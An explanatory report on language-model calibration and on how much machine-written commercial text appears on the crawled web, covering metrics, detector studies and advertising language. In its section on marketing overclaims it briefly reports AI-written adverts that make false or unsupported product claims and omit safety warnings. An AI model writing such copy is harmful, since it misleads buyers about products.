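# How overconfident AI-generated marketing text in web crawls affects the calibration of language models

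## What calibration is, and the claim under examination

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, when a program answers questions with 70% confidence, 70% of those answers should be right. Calibration differs from accuracy. A program that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, while one that is right 90% of the time and always reports certainty is overconfident.

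Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text, much of it from the public web. Many web pages exist to sell something, and language models now write a growing share of them. Sales copy has a reputation for sounding certain. It calls a supplement "proven", says that software "guarantees" results, and leaves out the doubts an encyclopedia would include. The worry is that a model that learns from enough of this text will answer with more confidence than its accuracy warrants. Whether that happens depends partly on which kind of confidence one measures, and partly on several steps between the web page and the finished chatbot, any of which may stop the effect.

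### Three kinds of confidence

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. For an answer $a$ to a question $q$, made up of the tokens $a_1$ to $a_n$, that is

$$P(a \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q) \times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \times \cdots \times P(a_n \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1}).$$

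The *answer probability* is the probability a model assigns to an answer. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, it exists whether or not anyone asks for it. It is easy to obtain on a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D. Free answers are harder because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings that give the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sample many responses to the same question, group them by meaning, and use the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence.

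*Stated confidence* is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. *Verbal confidence* is the certainty its wording conveys, whether or not anyone asked, as in "probably Paris", "Paris" or "undoubtedly Paris".

A model's answer probability, stated confidence and wording can differ in how well they are calibrated. Suppose a user asks a model when the (invented) town of Harwick opened its first tram line. The model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to 1904, 0.3 to 1906 and 0.1 to everything else, so it answers 1904. Checking whether 0.6 is well calibrated requires many questions. If the model's leading answer has a probability near 0.6 on each of a thousand questions, and 600 of those answers are correct, its answer probability is well calibrated on these questions. But if the model writes "95%" when asked for its confidence in each answer, its stated confidence is 35 percentage points too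 high. Wording such as "Harwick's first tram line definitely opened in 1904" also conveys far more than 60% certainty. A reader in a chat window sees only the text, which omits the uncertainty present in the probabilities.

### Measuring the gap

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

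$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers, $M$ the number of groups and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in group $m$. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 at 0.9 confidence and 40 at 0.6, and gets 70% of the first group and 55% of the second right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so ECE = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of zero.

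Because the formula uses absolute gaps, it doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. If the model had got 65% of the second group right, and so been slightly underconfident there, the ECE would still be 0.14. A rising ECE therefore doesn't prove that overconfidence is growing. The direction is visible only in the figures for each group, which researchers usually plot as a *reliability diagram*. The result also depends on how the answers are grouped, a weakness noted by Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023) in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*. If all 100 answers in the modified example go into a single group, the overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel, and the ECE falls to 0.10.

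A more serious problem is that a model can have an ECE of zero without separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In the original example, the model is right on 64 of its 100 answers. If it replaced both confidence figures with 0.64 for every answer, its ECE would fall to zero, but the user would learn nothing about which answers to check. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 100,000 questions with ten answers each. An estimator that always returned the overall average had an ECE of 0.00 but was no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

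The Brier score is harder to game than ECE. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. On the 100 answers above, the score is 0.250 for the original confidences, 0.230 for a constant 0.64, and 0.225 for a model that reports 0.70 for one group and 0.55 for the other. Most studies in this field still report ECE first.

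A model's measured calibration can depend heavily on which measure of confidence is used. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested Qwen3 30B, an openly available model, on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. In the version without any assistant training, the probabilities of the four options gave an ECE of 0.04. Asking the same version for a percentage on each option gave 0.40, and having it choose from seven phrases running from "very low" to "very high" gave 0.36. Some of this gap may come from the request itself, since this version had not been trained to follow instructions.

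This ordering does not always hold, however. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared 23 model variants in seven languages and found the same pattern on multiple-choice questions, where option probabilities were best calibrated and stated numbers worst. On free-form answers, which they checked for a few of the models, the average token probability did slightly worse than the wording (an ECE of 0.54 against 0.49). They attribute this to token probability tracking how fluent a sentence is, which has little to do with whether it is true.

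Stated confidence can also be well calibrated. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two recent commercial models for a confidence figure along with each answer to 99 trivia questions, and got ECEs of 0.03 and 0.05. These numbers are rough because each model made only eight or nine errors. In a separate check on the same answers, rewording the request for confidence changed the scores by 4 to 8 points on average. The researchers caution that such figures may be "learned rhetoric". *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) goes further, arguing that a stated confidence is just more generated text and that the model has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right. If that is correct, the calibration of stated confidence depends a good deal on who wrote the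 training text and what they were trying to sell.

### Hedges and boosters

Verbal confidence has to be measured differently, because words do not state a probability. A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may", "perhaps" or "reportedly". A *booster* strengthens a claim, such as "definitely", "proven" or "without a doubt". Translating these into probabilities is unreliable. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

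Ulmer and colleagues avoid the translation. They count how often boosters and hedges (in their terms, strengtheners and weakeners) accompany right and wrong answers, and summarise the counts with Yule's Y, a measure of association that the statistician George Udny Yule introduced in 1912. Take these invented counts:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a booster | 40 | 10 |
| Answers with a hedge | 20 | 20 |

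Call the four cells $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row. Then

$$Y = \frac{\sqrt{ad} - \sqrt{bc}}{\sqrt{ad} + \sqrt{bc}} = \frac{\sqrt{800} - \sqrt{200}}{\sqrt{800} + \sqrt{200}} \approx 0.33.$$

Y is 1 when every boosted answer is right and every hedged answer is wrong, 0 when the wording has no relation to correctness, and −1 when every boosted answer is wrong and every hedged answer is right. Scores for the commercial models that Ulmer and colleagues tested covered nearly this whole range, depending on the conversation.

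Yule's Y compares the accuracy of boosted and hedged answers but ignores overall accuracy. In the table, boosted answers are right 80% of the time and hedged ones 50%. A model whose boosted answers were right 30% of the time and whose hedged answers were right 10% would also score about 0.33, even though its boosters would be unwarranted. Y also leaves out answers with neither kind of marker, although a flat assertion can convey a lot of confidence. The score also depends on the word list. Ulmer and colleagues' list counts "likely" as a strengthener, but many readers would take it as a hedge.

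A blunter measure, the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong, partly fills the gap. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports that 15% of such answers were wrong for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 39% and 49% for two smaller models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family.

### How a web page becomes part of a chatbot

Training begins with a crawl, in which a program follows links across the web and saves the pages it finds. Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a new crawl about every month. Developers extract the main text from each page, leaving out menus and similar elements. They then remove duplicates, filter pages with simple rules, and often run a *quality classifier*, a small model that scores pages so that developers can drop those with low scores. They use the remaining text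 for *pretraining*, the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a text. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a *base model*, which will continue any text it is given. *Post-training* then uses example conversations, human preferences and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant, and this stage can itself damage calibration.

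### The claim as a chain

The worry about marketing text consists of five separate claims, all of which must be true for the effect to reach a user by that route.

1. *Promotional AI-generated text is common on the crawled web.* Promotional text is text whose main purpose is to sell or advertise. Machine-written pages could be plentiful and mostly not commercial, or sales pages plentiful and mostly human work.
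2. *It overclaims*, which means that it asserts more, or more firmly, than the evidence supports. Emphatic wording does not settle this, since "definitely waterproof" is a fair description of a waterproof jacket.
3. *It survives filtering.* A quality classifier might remove most of it. It might also favour it, if clean grammar and tidy structure earn high scores.
4. *Pretraining absorbs its confidence.* The alternative is that a model learns to recognise sales copy as a genre and produces that tone only when someone asks for an advertisement.
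5. *Post-training leaves the effect in place.* Later training could erase it, or bury it under a larger overconfidence from another source.

The claim about pretraining could refer to two different effects, which need different tests. A model might pick up only the tone of marketing text, writing more boosters (words such as "definitely") and higher percentages while its answer probabilities stay the same. Measuring only answer probabilities would miss this change. Alternatively, thousands of pages repeating the same false product claim might raise the probability the model assigns to the false answer. Tests on unrelated questions could miss this effect, because calibration is always measured on a particular set of questions. A model may be well calibrated on trivia and still be far too sure that a supplement improves sleep.

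As of December 2026, no known experiment tests the whole chain by training otherwise identical models on different amounts of AI-written marketing text and comparing their calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that when developers use a miscalibrated model to generate training data, the next model learns from its confident errors. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes a similar loop in which narrow, stereotyped outputs feed the next round of training. Both discuss training on machine output in general, not marketing text in particular.

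We can't track a calibration trend across successive commercial models, because developers rarely publish the figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families or releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found calibration results in none. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment. It varies the share of machine-written task examples and tracks expected calibration error (ECE), but it uses no marketing text and explicitly leaves web contamination out of its scope.

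## How much of the crawled web is machine-written, and how much of that is commercial

The first claim in the chain, that promotional AI-generated text is common on the crawled web, combines two quantities that researchers have mostly studied separately. Several teams have estimated how much web text is AI-generated. Their headline figures for 2025 and 2026 range from 10% to 35%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted as a page. There is less evidence on how much of this text exists to make money, and it comes mainly from one study, which classified whole sites.

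### Three estimates of the machine-written share

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimate that about 24% of pages in the August 2026 Common Crawl snapshot contained text that a language model had generated or revised. The share was close to zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024, and has grown by about 8 points a year since January 2025. Their sample is the largest, with 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026.

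The machine-written share is 32.8% on English-only pages and 17.0% on pages without any English. The non-English figure is less reliable, because the main detector caught only 36% of the non-English machine text in a benchmark. By domain, the estimates are 29.5% for .com, 14.6% for .org and about 6% for both .edu and .gov. The .edu and .gov pages, where one would expect the least advertising, also have the least machine-written text. But a .com address doesn't make a page commercial, since anyone can register one.

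Most of the growth in AI-generated text has come from sites that few others link to. The researchers sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a domain by how many others link to it and how well linked those are. In the top tier, which consists of a few hundred platforms and institutions such as WordPress.org and the European Union, 11.6% of pages contained AI-generated text. In the bottom tier, which holds 90% of all domains, 27.5% did. The two lowest tiers together account for 79% of the rise since December 2021. They include the sites of a Louisville dog-walking service, a French roofing contractor and a Swedish rabbit breeder. Many such sites have something to sell, but the study did not sort pages by purpose.

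Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, an essay for the Pew Research Center. They used the same archive and the same main detector, drew 10,000 English pages from each crawl, and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of the pages from the July 2026 crawl. Many of the sampled pages are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Among pages with a later publication date, the share was 35%.

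Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, studied only newly published sites. They sampled sites from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025, took the oldest stored copy of each page, and scored its longest paragraph if that paragraph was in English and had at least 100 words. They classed about 35% of the sites newly published in the first half of 2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

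The two 35% figures are not directly comparable, because one describes sites that were new in early 2025 and the other describes pages from any time between late 2022 and July 2026. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in the Pew Research Center sample have a publication date in their code, and according to the methodology, these are not a random subset of the web. News articles and blog posts are probably more likely to have a date than shops' product pages. Both figures do support the point that machine-written text makes up a much larger share of new text than of the whole web, which still holds decades of older pages.

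### Why the same archive gives 10% and 33%

The gap between the two Common Crawl studies is wider than it first appears. Bestvater and colleagues sampled only English pages, so their 10% should be compared with the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for English-only pages, not the 24% for all languages. Timing explains almost none of this gap, because the crawls are a month apart and the English-only share has been rising by about 11 points a year, or one point a month. The definition of an English page explains a little more, since including pages that mix English with another language lowers the estimate from Visokay and colleagues to about 28%.

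The remaining differences lie in how each team prepared and scored the pages.

| | Pew Research Center | Visokay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Text that AI wrote or substantially edited | Text that AI generated or revised |
| Text scored | Body text from Common Crawl's own text files | Main text, after a tool removes menus and similar elements |
| Minimum length | None stated | 500 characters, about 80 English words |
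| Cut-off for the Open Pangram detector | A score of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, to match a commercial version | The score that flags 1% of human-written benchmark texts |
| Correction for detector errors | None | For both false alarms and misses |
| Sampling | Simple random sample | Sample by PageRank tier, then weights to match all eligible pages |

The choice of pages and text probably matters most. About 42% of the pages in the archive fail the 500-character test, among them login screens and pages that are mostly navigation. A study with no minimum length keeps these pages in its denominator, although they contain little text for a detector to flag. Visokay and colleagues report that the same detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English captures without text extraction, which would remove well over half of the gap. The 10% figure lies below this range, although they write that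 the range "brackets" it, and they do not show their calculation. If 32.8% of eligible pages contain AI text, 58% of pages are eligible, and the ineligible pages contain none, the overall share is 19%, which matches the top of their range.

Text extraction could explain some of what is left. Common Crawl's text files leave out the HTML code but keep menus, cookie notices and footers. A machine-written article might get a lower score with this material around it than it would alone. This is conjecture, since neither team scored the same pages with and without the surrounding material. In a related test, Dolezal and colleagues wrapped machine-written text in HTML, which changed the Binoculars detector's scores but not those of the commercial Pangram detector. That result may not apply here, because HTML code differs from menu text and Open Pangram is a different model from the commercial detector.

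The cut-offs may also differ in strictness. On pages from before ChatGPT, almost every flag is a false alarm. The Pew Research Center cut-off flagged about 1% of such pages, while Visokay and colleagues' cut-off flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. They oversampled heavily linked domains, where false alarms are more common, and weighting the tiers by their share of pages lowers their rate to about 3%. That still suggests their cut-off is looser, although the difference in text preparation could produce the same pattern.

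Error correction has a smaller effect than one might expect. Let $\pi$ be the true share of machine-written pages, $s$ the detector's sensitivity (the share of machine-written pages it flags) and $f$ its false-positive rate (the share of human-written pages it flags). The share of all pages it flags is then

$$r = \pi s + (1-\pi) f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

Open Pangram detected 72.5% of fully machine-written English text on benchmarks that were not part of its training data. At that sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 4.5%, it would flag 26.8% of pages if the true share were 32.8%, so the correction would add six points. The full statistical model, which estimates the error rates along with the prevalence, implies a sensitivity above 90% on English pages, which would make the correction smaller. Correcting the lower figure doesn't close the gap either. With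 a flagged share of 10%, a false-positive rate of 1% and the same 72.5% sensitivity, the true share would be about 13%.

The sampling designs should not matter much, because both aim to represent pages in proportion to their numbers. The documented differences in what counts as a page therefore explain most of the gap. Text preparation and the cut-off are plausible but untested explanations for the rest. The higher estimate is more relevant to what models learn from, since training text goes through similar extraction and filtering.

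### How far to trust the detectors

The 24% figure depends on an assumption about how the detector's error rates change over time. A rise in flagged pages after 2021 can come from more machine-written text or from the detector wrongly flagging more human text. Visokay and colleagues assume that the error rates changed once, at the start of the generative-AI period, and then stayed constant. Under that assumption, reasonable variants of their model give between 22.3% and 24.2%. In a pilot on part of the data, they instead let the false-positive rate change from crawl to crawl, and the estimate for the end of the series ranged from 9% to 22%. They could not determine from the data which version was correct. The upward trend and the ordering of .com above .edu and .gov are much more certain than the exact level, and both also appear in the Pew Research Center data.

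The estimate also depends more on one detector, Open Pangram, than Visokay and colleagues intended. They added Binoculars as an independent check on English pages, but it performed close to chance on real web pages. It flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in recent crawls. Open Pangram is a language model trained on labelled human and machine text. Binoculars, which has no such training, uses a pair of language models to compare how predictable a text is with how predictable one would expect it to be, and treats unusually predictable text as machine-written. It therefore doesn't need retraining for every new model, as long as new models keep writing predictably.

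### Finding sites that machines wrote

The most useful study of commercial motive, *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), nevertheless relies on Binoculars. It looks for sites whose informational prose comes mostly from language models, with little human input. This excludes sites where people write the articles and use a chatbot to polish them. The definition is stricter than the one in the page studies, which count even a single AI-edited page.

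When few sites are machine-written, even a low false-positive rate can make many of a detector's flags wrong. If 5% of sites are machine-written and a detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, about one in six flagged sites will be human-written. By classifying whole sites and combining the scores of many pages from each, the researchers could reduce the false-positive rate to far below 1%.

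After extracting the main text, the researchers keep a page only if it is in English, has at least 200 tokens, passes rules that filter out lists and repetitive text, and shares no more than half its content with other pages on the site. Only 20.7% of the Common Crawl pages they collected passed. They then use Binoculars to score 15 of the remaining pages per site, where a lower score means more machine-like text. They feed nine percentiles of these scores (the 10th, 20th and so on up to the 90th) to a linear classifier, which compares their weighted sum with a threshold.

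The classifier was trained and tested on sites of known origin. The human-written examples were 10,000 sites that Common Crawl had archived in 2014. The machine-written examples were 1,172 of those sites with their text replaced. A language model wrote a short description of each page, and a fresh session of the same model wrote a new page from the description alone. Across 30 trials with different random splits of the data, the classifier typically mislabelled no more than 0.12% of the human-written sites and missed no more than 1.5% of the machine-written ones. It would have missed 15% with one page per site instead of 15. One of the human-written sites it mislabelled hosts the Bible, which is highly predictable to language models because it is so common in their training data.

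These error rates hold only for older models. In September 2026 the researchers generated 67 new sites with the website builder Wix, which had just overhauled its AI tools, and the classifier missed all of them. It had missed about 2% of the Wix sites they generated in April 2025. They then tested nine models from 2026. The classifier missed every site by GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, and most of those by Claude Sonnet 5.5. The commercial Pangram detector correctly labelled all 660 new Wix posts they tried and all 660 human pages from 2014, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

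The counts are therefore lower bounds, and they fall further below the true figure over time. Of 117,069 Common Crawl sites with enough usable pages, 7.3% were machine-written. The share was 2.0% among sites whose earliest sampled page dated from the second half of 2022. It rose to 25.0% for those from the first half of 2025, dipped in the following half-year, and was 20.9% for January to July 2026. He and Govindan suspect that the share dipped because newer models evade detection. Page-level estimates by Visokay and colleagues support this explanation, since they kept rising through the same period.

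Machine-like text also appears on older sites. Among 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's launch, 14% had clearly more machine-like text afterwards, compared with 1% when the dates were shuffled at random. Other sites changed owners or purpose. CGS.org, once the address of a non-profit centre for governmental studies, later carried generic articles on subjects from the weather to tattoos.

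### What the machine-written sites are for

He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive on 79.6% of the machine-written sites in their Common Crawl sample, against 59.9% of the others. They counted a site if it had adverts or affiliate links, which pay the site's owner a commission when a reader buys something. They also counted it if an open-weight language model, given up to five of its pages, classified its main purpose as commercial, such as offering a paid service. In a second sample, of sites from 10,000 how-to searches on Bing, the incentive was about equally common on machine-written and other sites, possibly because how-to searches mostly lead to sites that make money from visitors, whoever writes them.

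"Financial incentive" is broad enough to include both a plumber's site with a booking form and a magazine with banner adverts. The site categories, which pool both samples, give a better idea of who is publishing machine-written text.

| Main purpose of site | Machine-written sites (10,070) | Other sites (13,851) |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a service | 35.5% | 29.0% |
| Editorial or publishing | 29.1% | 23.0% |
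| Online shop | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| Affiliate or search-engine content | 9.8% | 6.4% |
| Selling software subscriptions | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Personal or organisational | 2.3% | 20.3% |
| Other | 5.7% | 8.4% |

Services, shops and software sellers together make up 53% of the machine-written sites and 42% of the others. Their texts are the closest to ordinary promotional text, since the publisher is also the seller. Almost all of the difference comes from personal and organisational sites, because people rarely use a language model to write their own sites or those of their clubs and associations. Machine-written sites are more commercial than the web as a whole, but when personal and organisational sites are excluded, they are about as likely as other sites to sell something directly (54% compared with 53%).

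The editorial sites include some very large operations. The biggest group that He and Govindan found is 18 sites that share one account with AdSense, Google's advertising service, and therefore one payee. The sites cover recipes, home and lifestyle topics, and each is built around a narrow keyword such as eggs. Each attributes all its articles to a single fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait. Each site has between 8,358 and 26,316 posts, and together they have more than 290,000. A survey that counts sites would count this group as 18, but a crawler may find hundreds of thousands of pages there.

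Another group, of 32 near-identical sites, has a commercial motive that is easy to miss. The sites publish general articles on subjects such as jewellery and science, with no adverts or affiliate links. The articles are there to carry links, and every site links to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links to site owners who want to rank higher in search results.

### Content farms

Both groups are content farms, meaning sites or groups of sites that mass-produce pages to earn money from search visits or links. The most widely quoted count comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Its tracking page, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, listed 3,006 AI content farms in March 2026, the latest count available. The number had more than doubled in a year, and NewsGuard reported growth of 300 to 500 sites a month.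 To find these sites, Pangram's software flags news and information sites with a substantial share of AI-generated content, and analysts then remove the false alarms.

That count measures something narrower than machine-written commercial text. To be included, according to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*, a site must also fail to disclose its use of AI and look as if people wrote its articles. It may exist to spread propaganda rather than to earn money. The plumber's blog and the online shop fall outside the definition. The total also depends heavily on who does the counting and where they look. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports a separate count of more than 15,000 in French alone, five times the NewsGuard figure. By comparison, DeGenTWeb found 8,526 machine-written sites of all kinds in a sample of 117,069.

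Content farms also start and stop publishing. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites ...* that Brown Brothers Media, which bought failing news sites and filled them with AI text, stopped publishing in September 2026 after their investigation. Stopping does not remove pages that crawls have already stored.

### The missing number

Multiplying the share of English pages that contain AI-generated text (32.8%) by the share of machine-written sites that have a financial incentive (79.6%) gives about 26%, but this is not a valid estimate of the share of English pages that are both AI-generated and commercial. The 32.8% includes human pages that a model has revised, whereas the 79.6% covers sites that models wrote almost entirely. The 79.6% also counts every site equally, whether it has 15 pages or 26,000, and leaves out sites that the newest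 models wrote.

The share of pages with AI-generated text can also differ from the share of training tokens that are AI-generated. Visokay and colleagues found AI-generated text on 30.2% of pages with 300 words or more, but on only 15.2% of pages with fewer than 150 words. Longer pages contribute more tokens, so this difference would push the token share above the page share. However, part of the text on an AI-edited page is human-written, and developers filter the crawl before they train on it. No known study reports what share of training tokens is both AI-generated and promotional, and it can't be calculated from the figures above.

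Finally, text written to make money does not necessarily overclaim. A heating firm's machine-written guide to bleeding a radiator exists to attract customers, but every sentence in it may be correct and suitably cautious. The site about eggs earns advertising money from visits whether or not its articles exaggerate. Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the tone and accuracy of web text changed as the AI share rose, but they did not separate commercial pages from the rest.

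## Whether marketing text overclaims, and whether machines make it worse

Sales copy is usually upbeat, but it can still be accurate. Four of its features are easy to confuse: a positive tone, expressions of certainty without hedges, praise too vague to check, and false factual claims. Only some of these can affect a model's calibration. Tone is easy to measure across millions of pages, but false claims are hard to count because that requires knowing the facts about each product.

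### One description, phrase by phrase

An advert for an invented steel bottle might read, "Meet the Tarn, your cheerful companion on every walk. It's the finest bottle you'll ever own. It's guaranteed to keep drinks hot for 12 hours, the steel doesn't dent, and the lining may help water taste fresher." Suppose that in the maker's tests, tea stayed hot for 12 hours and the steel dented in a one-metre fall, but nobody tested the lining.

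| Phrase | Label | Maker's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "your cheerful companion on every walk" | Positive tone | Nothing to test |
| "the finest bottle you'll ever own" | Vague praise | Nothing to test |
| "guaranteed to keep drinks hot for 12 hours" | Booster, no hedge | Supports the claim |
| "the steel doesn't dent" | False factual claim | Contradicts the claim |
| "may help water taste fresher" | Hedged claim | None |

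The cheerful tone of marketing text doesn't directly affect calibration. Advertising lawyers would call "the finest bottle you'll ever own" *puffery*, a boast so vague that a reasonable buyer wouldn't take it as fact. Such a boast can't be judged true or false, so there is no accuracy to compare with confidence. Puffery could still affect the confidence a model expresses in words if the model carried the boasting over into factual answers.

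Boosters are a problem when writers use them whether or not the claim is true. In this advert, the booster accompanies a true claim and the false claim is stated flatly, without one, so counting boosters would flag the wrong phrase. If repeated often enough, the false claim could distort a model's answer probabilities. The hedged phrase also overclaims, since the maker has no evidence for it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) classes such wording as "weasel words", giving the example "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases."

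Adverts written by language models contain the same mixture. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes a suitcase advert that promises "unbreakable" resilience, although the product record only calls the shell scratch-resistant and tough. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines a phone advert that a group of AI agents wrote and approved. The advert claims that a 10x digital zoom works "without losing quality", which is physically impossible, and calls the charging "rapid" without giving a charging time. It also recommends the phone to adventurers but omits the maker's warning against using it at the beach or pool. Counting boosters or checking each sentence would not catch that omission.

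The line between puffery and misrepresentation isn't always clear. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) compares three machine-written pitches for a watch case. One doesn't mention the material, one praises "high-quality materials", and one says the case is silicone, which isn't in the product description. The paper treats the praise as a grey area and the silicone claim as clear misrepresentation, which could be unlawful under the US ban on deceptive commercial practices. The case may really be silicone, but the model had no evidence for it.

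### How human advertisers write

The available counts support advertising's reputation for sounding certain, though they cover little text. *Metadiscourse Markers and Persuasion in Saudi Influencers' Snapchat Advertising Discourse* (Alghammas and Alotaibi, 2025) transcribed 88 adverts by 20 influencers, about 27,000 words, and counted the expressions with which speakers take a stance or address the audience. Boosters, which express certainty, made up 12.2% of these markers, and hedges made up 3.3%. Some of the hedges had nothing to do with the product's quality, as in the paper's example of a speaker saying that cleaners have come "for almost two or three years".

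These adverts are spoken, and the figures are shares of all markers, so they can't be compared with rates per thousand words in news or academic prose. Alghammas and Alotaibi also summarise a study of Chinese live-stream selling, in which boosters were frequent and hedges less common.

The closest evidence comparing genres comes from university press releases. *Between detachment and commitment* compares 30 academic articles with the releases that promoted them. The releases used many boosters but also kept some hedges to acknowledge scientific uncertainty. The comparison is useful because both texts describe the same findings, but a press office promoting research may be more careful than a shop selling supplements.

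Much less is known about how often human-written marketing is false. *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (2025) cites earlier research to support the claim that many product adverts lack accurate or sufficient scientific citations, but gives no figure. Claims without adequate citations can also be true.

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides a measured baseline for overclaiming in one small market. The researchers took 20 data tools from an online store, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram, that fetch details such as a product's price or an account's follower count. They ran each tool on 30 products or accounts and checked which of 12 kinds of detail, or fields, it returned. A field counted as overclaimed if the description promised it but the tool returned it for fewer than half of the products or accounts. The vendors' original descriptions averaged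 0.4 overclaimed fields on Amazon and 0.2 on Instagram. Most descriptions therefore overclaimed none of the 12 fields, although some vendors may have used a language model to write them. The count deliberately excludes vague phrases such as "all product data".

### Whether models sound more certain than people

Comparisons of human and machine text reach opposite conclusions depending on the genre. In argumentative essays, models don't sound promotional. *Rhetorical distinctions* finds that ChatGPT's essays contain significantly fewer hedges than those of British university students, but also fewer boosters, which gives them a more impersonal tone. Shalevska's *Hedges and Boosters in AI and Human Writing* compares 100 essays by GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, with 100 by humans. The machine essays used "may" very often and contained no boosters. If all machine-written text read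 like this, more of it would make the web sound less certain.

Hedges become scarcer when the task is persuasion. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that people trying to sway quiz-takers used hedges roughly 40% more often than models did. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) reports that texts in which models intensified the persuasion contained more comparative and superlative adverbs, such as "faster" and "best", than human persuasive texts. These words suggest emphasis, but they are not strictly boosters, since "faster" may be a plain fact.

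The most likely explanation is that models follow the conventions of the genre the user requests, using "may" in essays and fewer hedges in persuasive text. The model and its training probably matter too, since the essay studies used ChatGPT, while the persuasion comparison included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. These studies covered essays and quiz advice, not product descriptions. *Machine Generated Product Advertisements* (Ghosh, 2024) compared human descriptions of 100 products with descriptions by four models, but scored them on qualities such as sentiment, readability and persuasiveness. No known study counts hedges and boosters in matched sets of human and machine-written product copy.

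### What changed on the web as machine-written text spread

The studies above used texts that researchers had requested or selected. Dolezal and colleagues looked for changes in published web text instead. For each monthly sample of new sites, they calculated an AI score from how much of its text was AI-generated or AI-assisted. They tested whether six other properties of the text rose or fell with that score.

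| Hypothesis | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas shrinks | Average similarity in meaning between pairs of pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Factual errors increase | Share of checked claims that evidence refutes | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Tone becomes more positive | Share of pages that a sentiment model labels positive | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Links to outside sources decline | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
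| Text becomes longer and emptier | How far a standard program compresses it | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Writing styles converge | Overlap in three-character sequences between pages | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Most of the US adults surveyed agreed with each hypothesis, but only the changes in tone and in range of ideas were statistically significant. Both would remain significant after correcting for six tests. But a correlation between monthly series is weak evidence of cause, since anything else that changed steadily over the same period would also correlate with the AI score.

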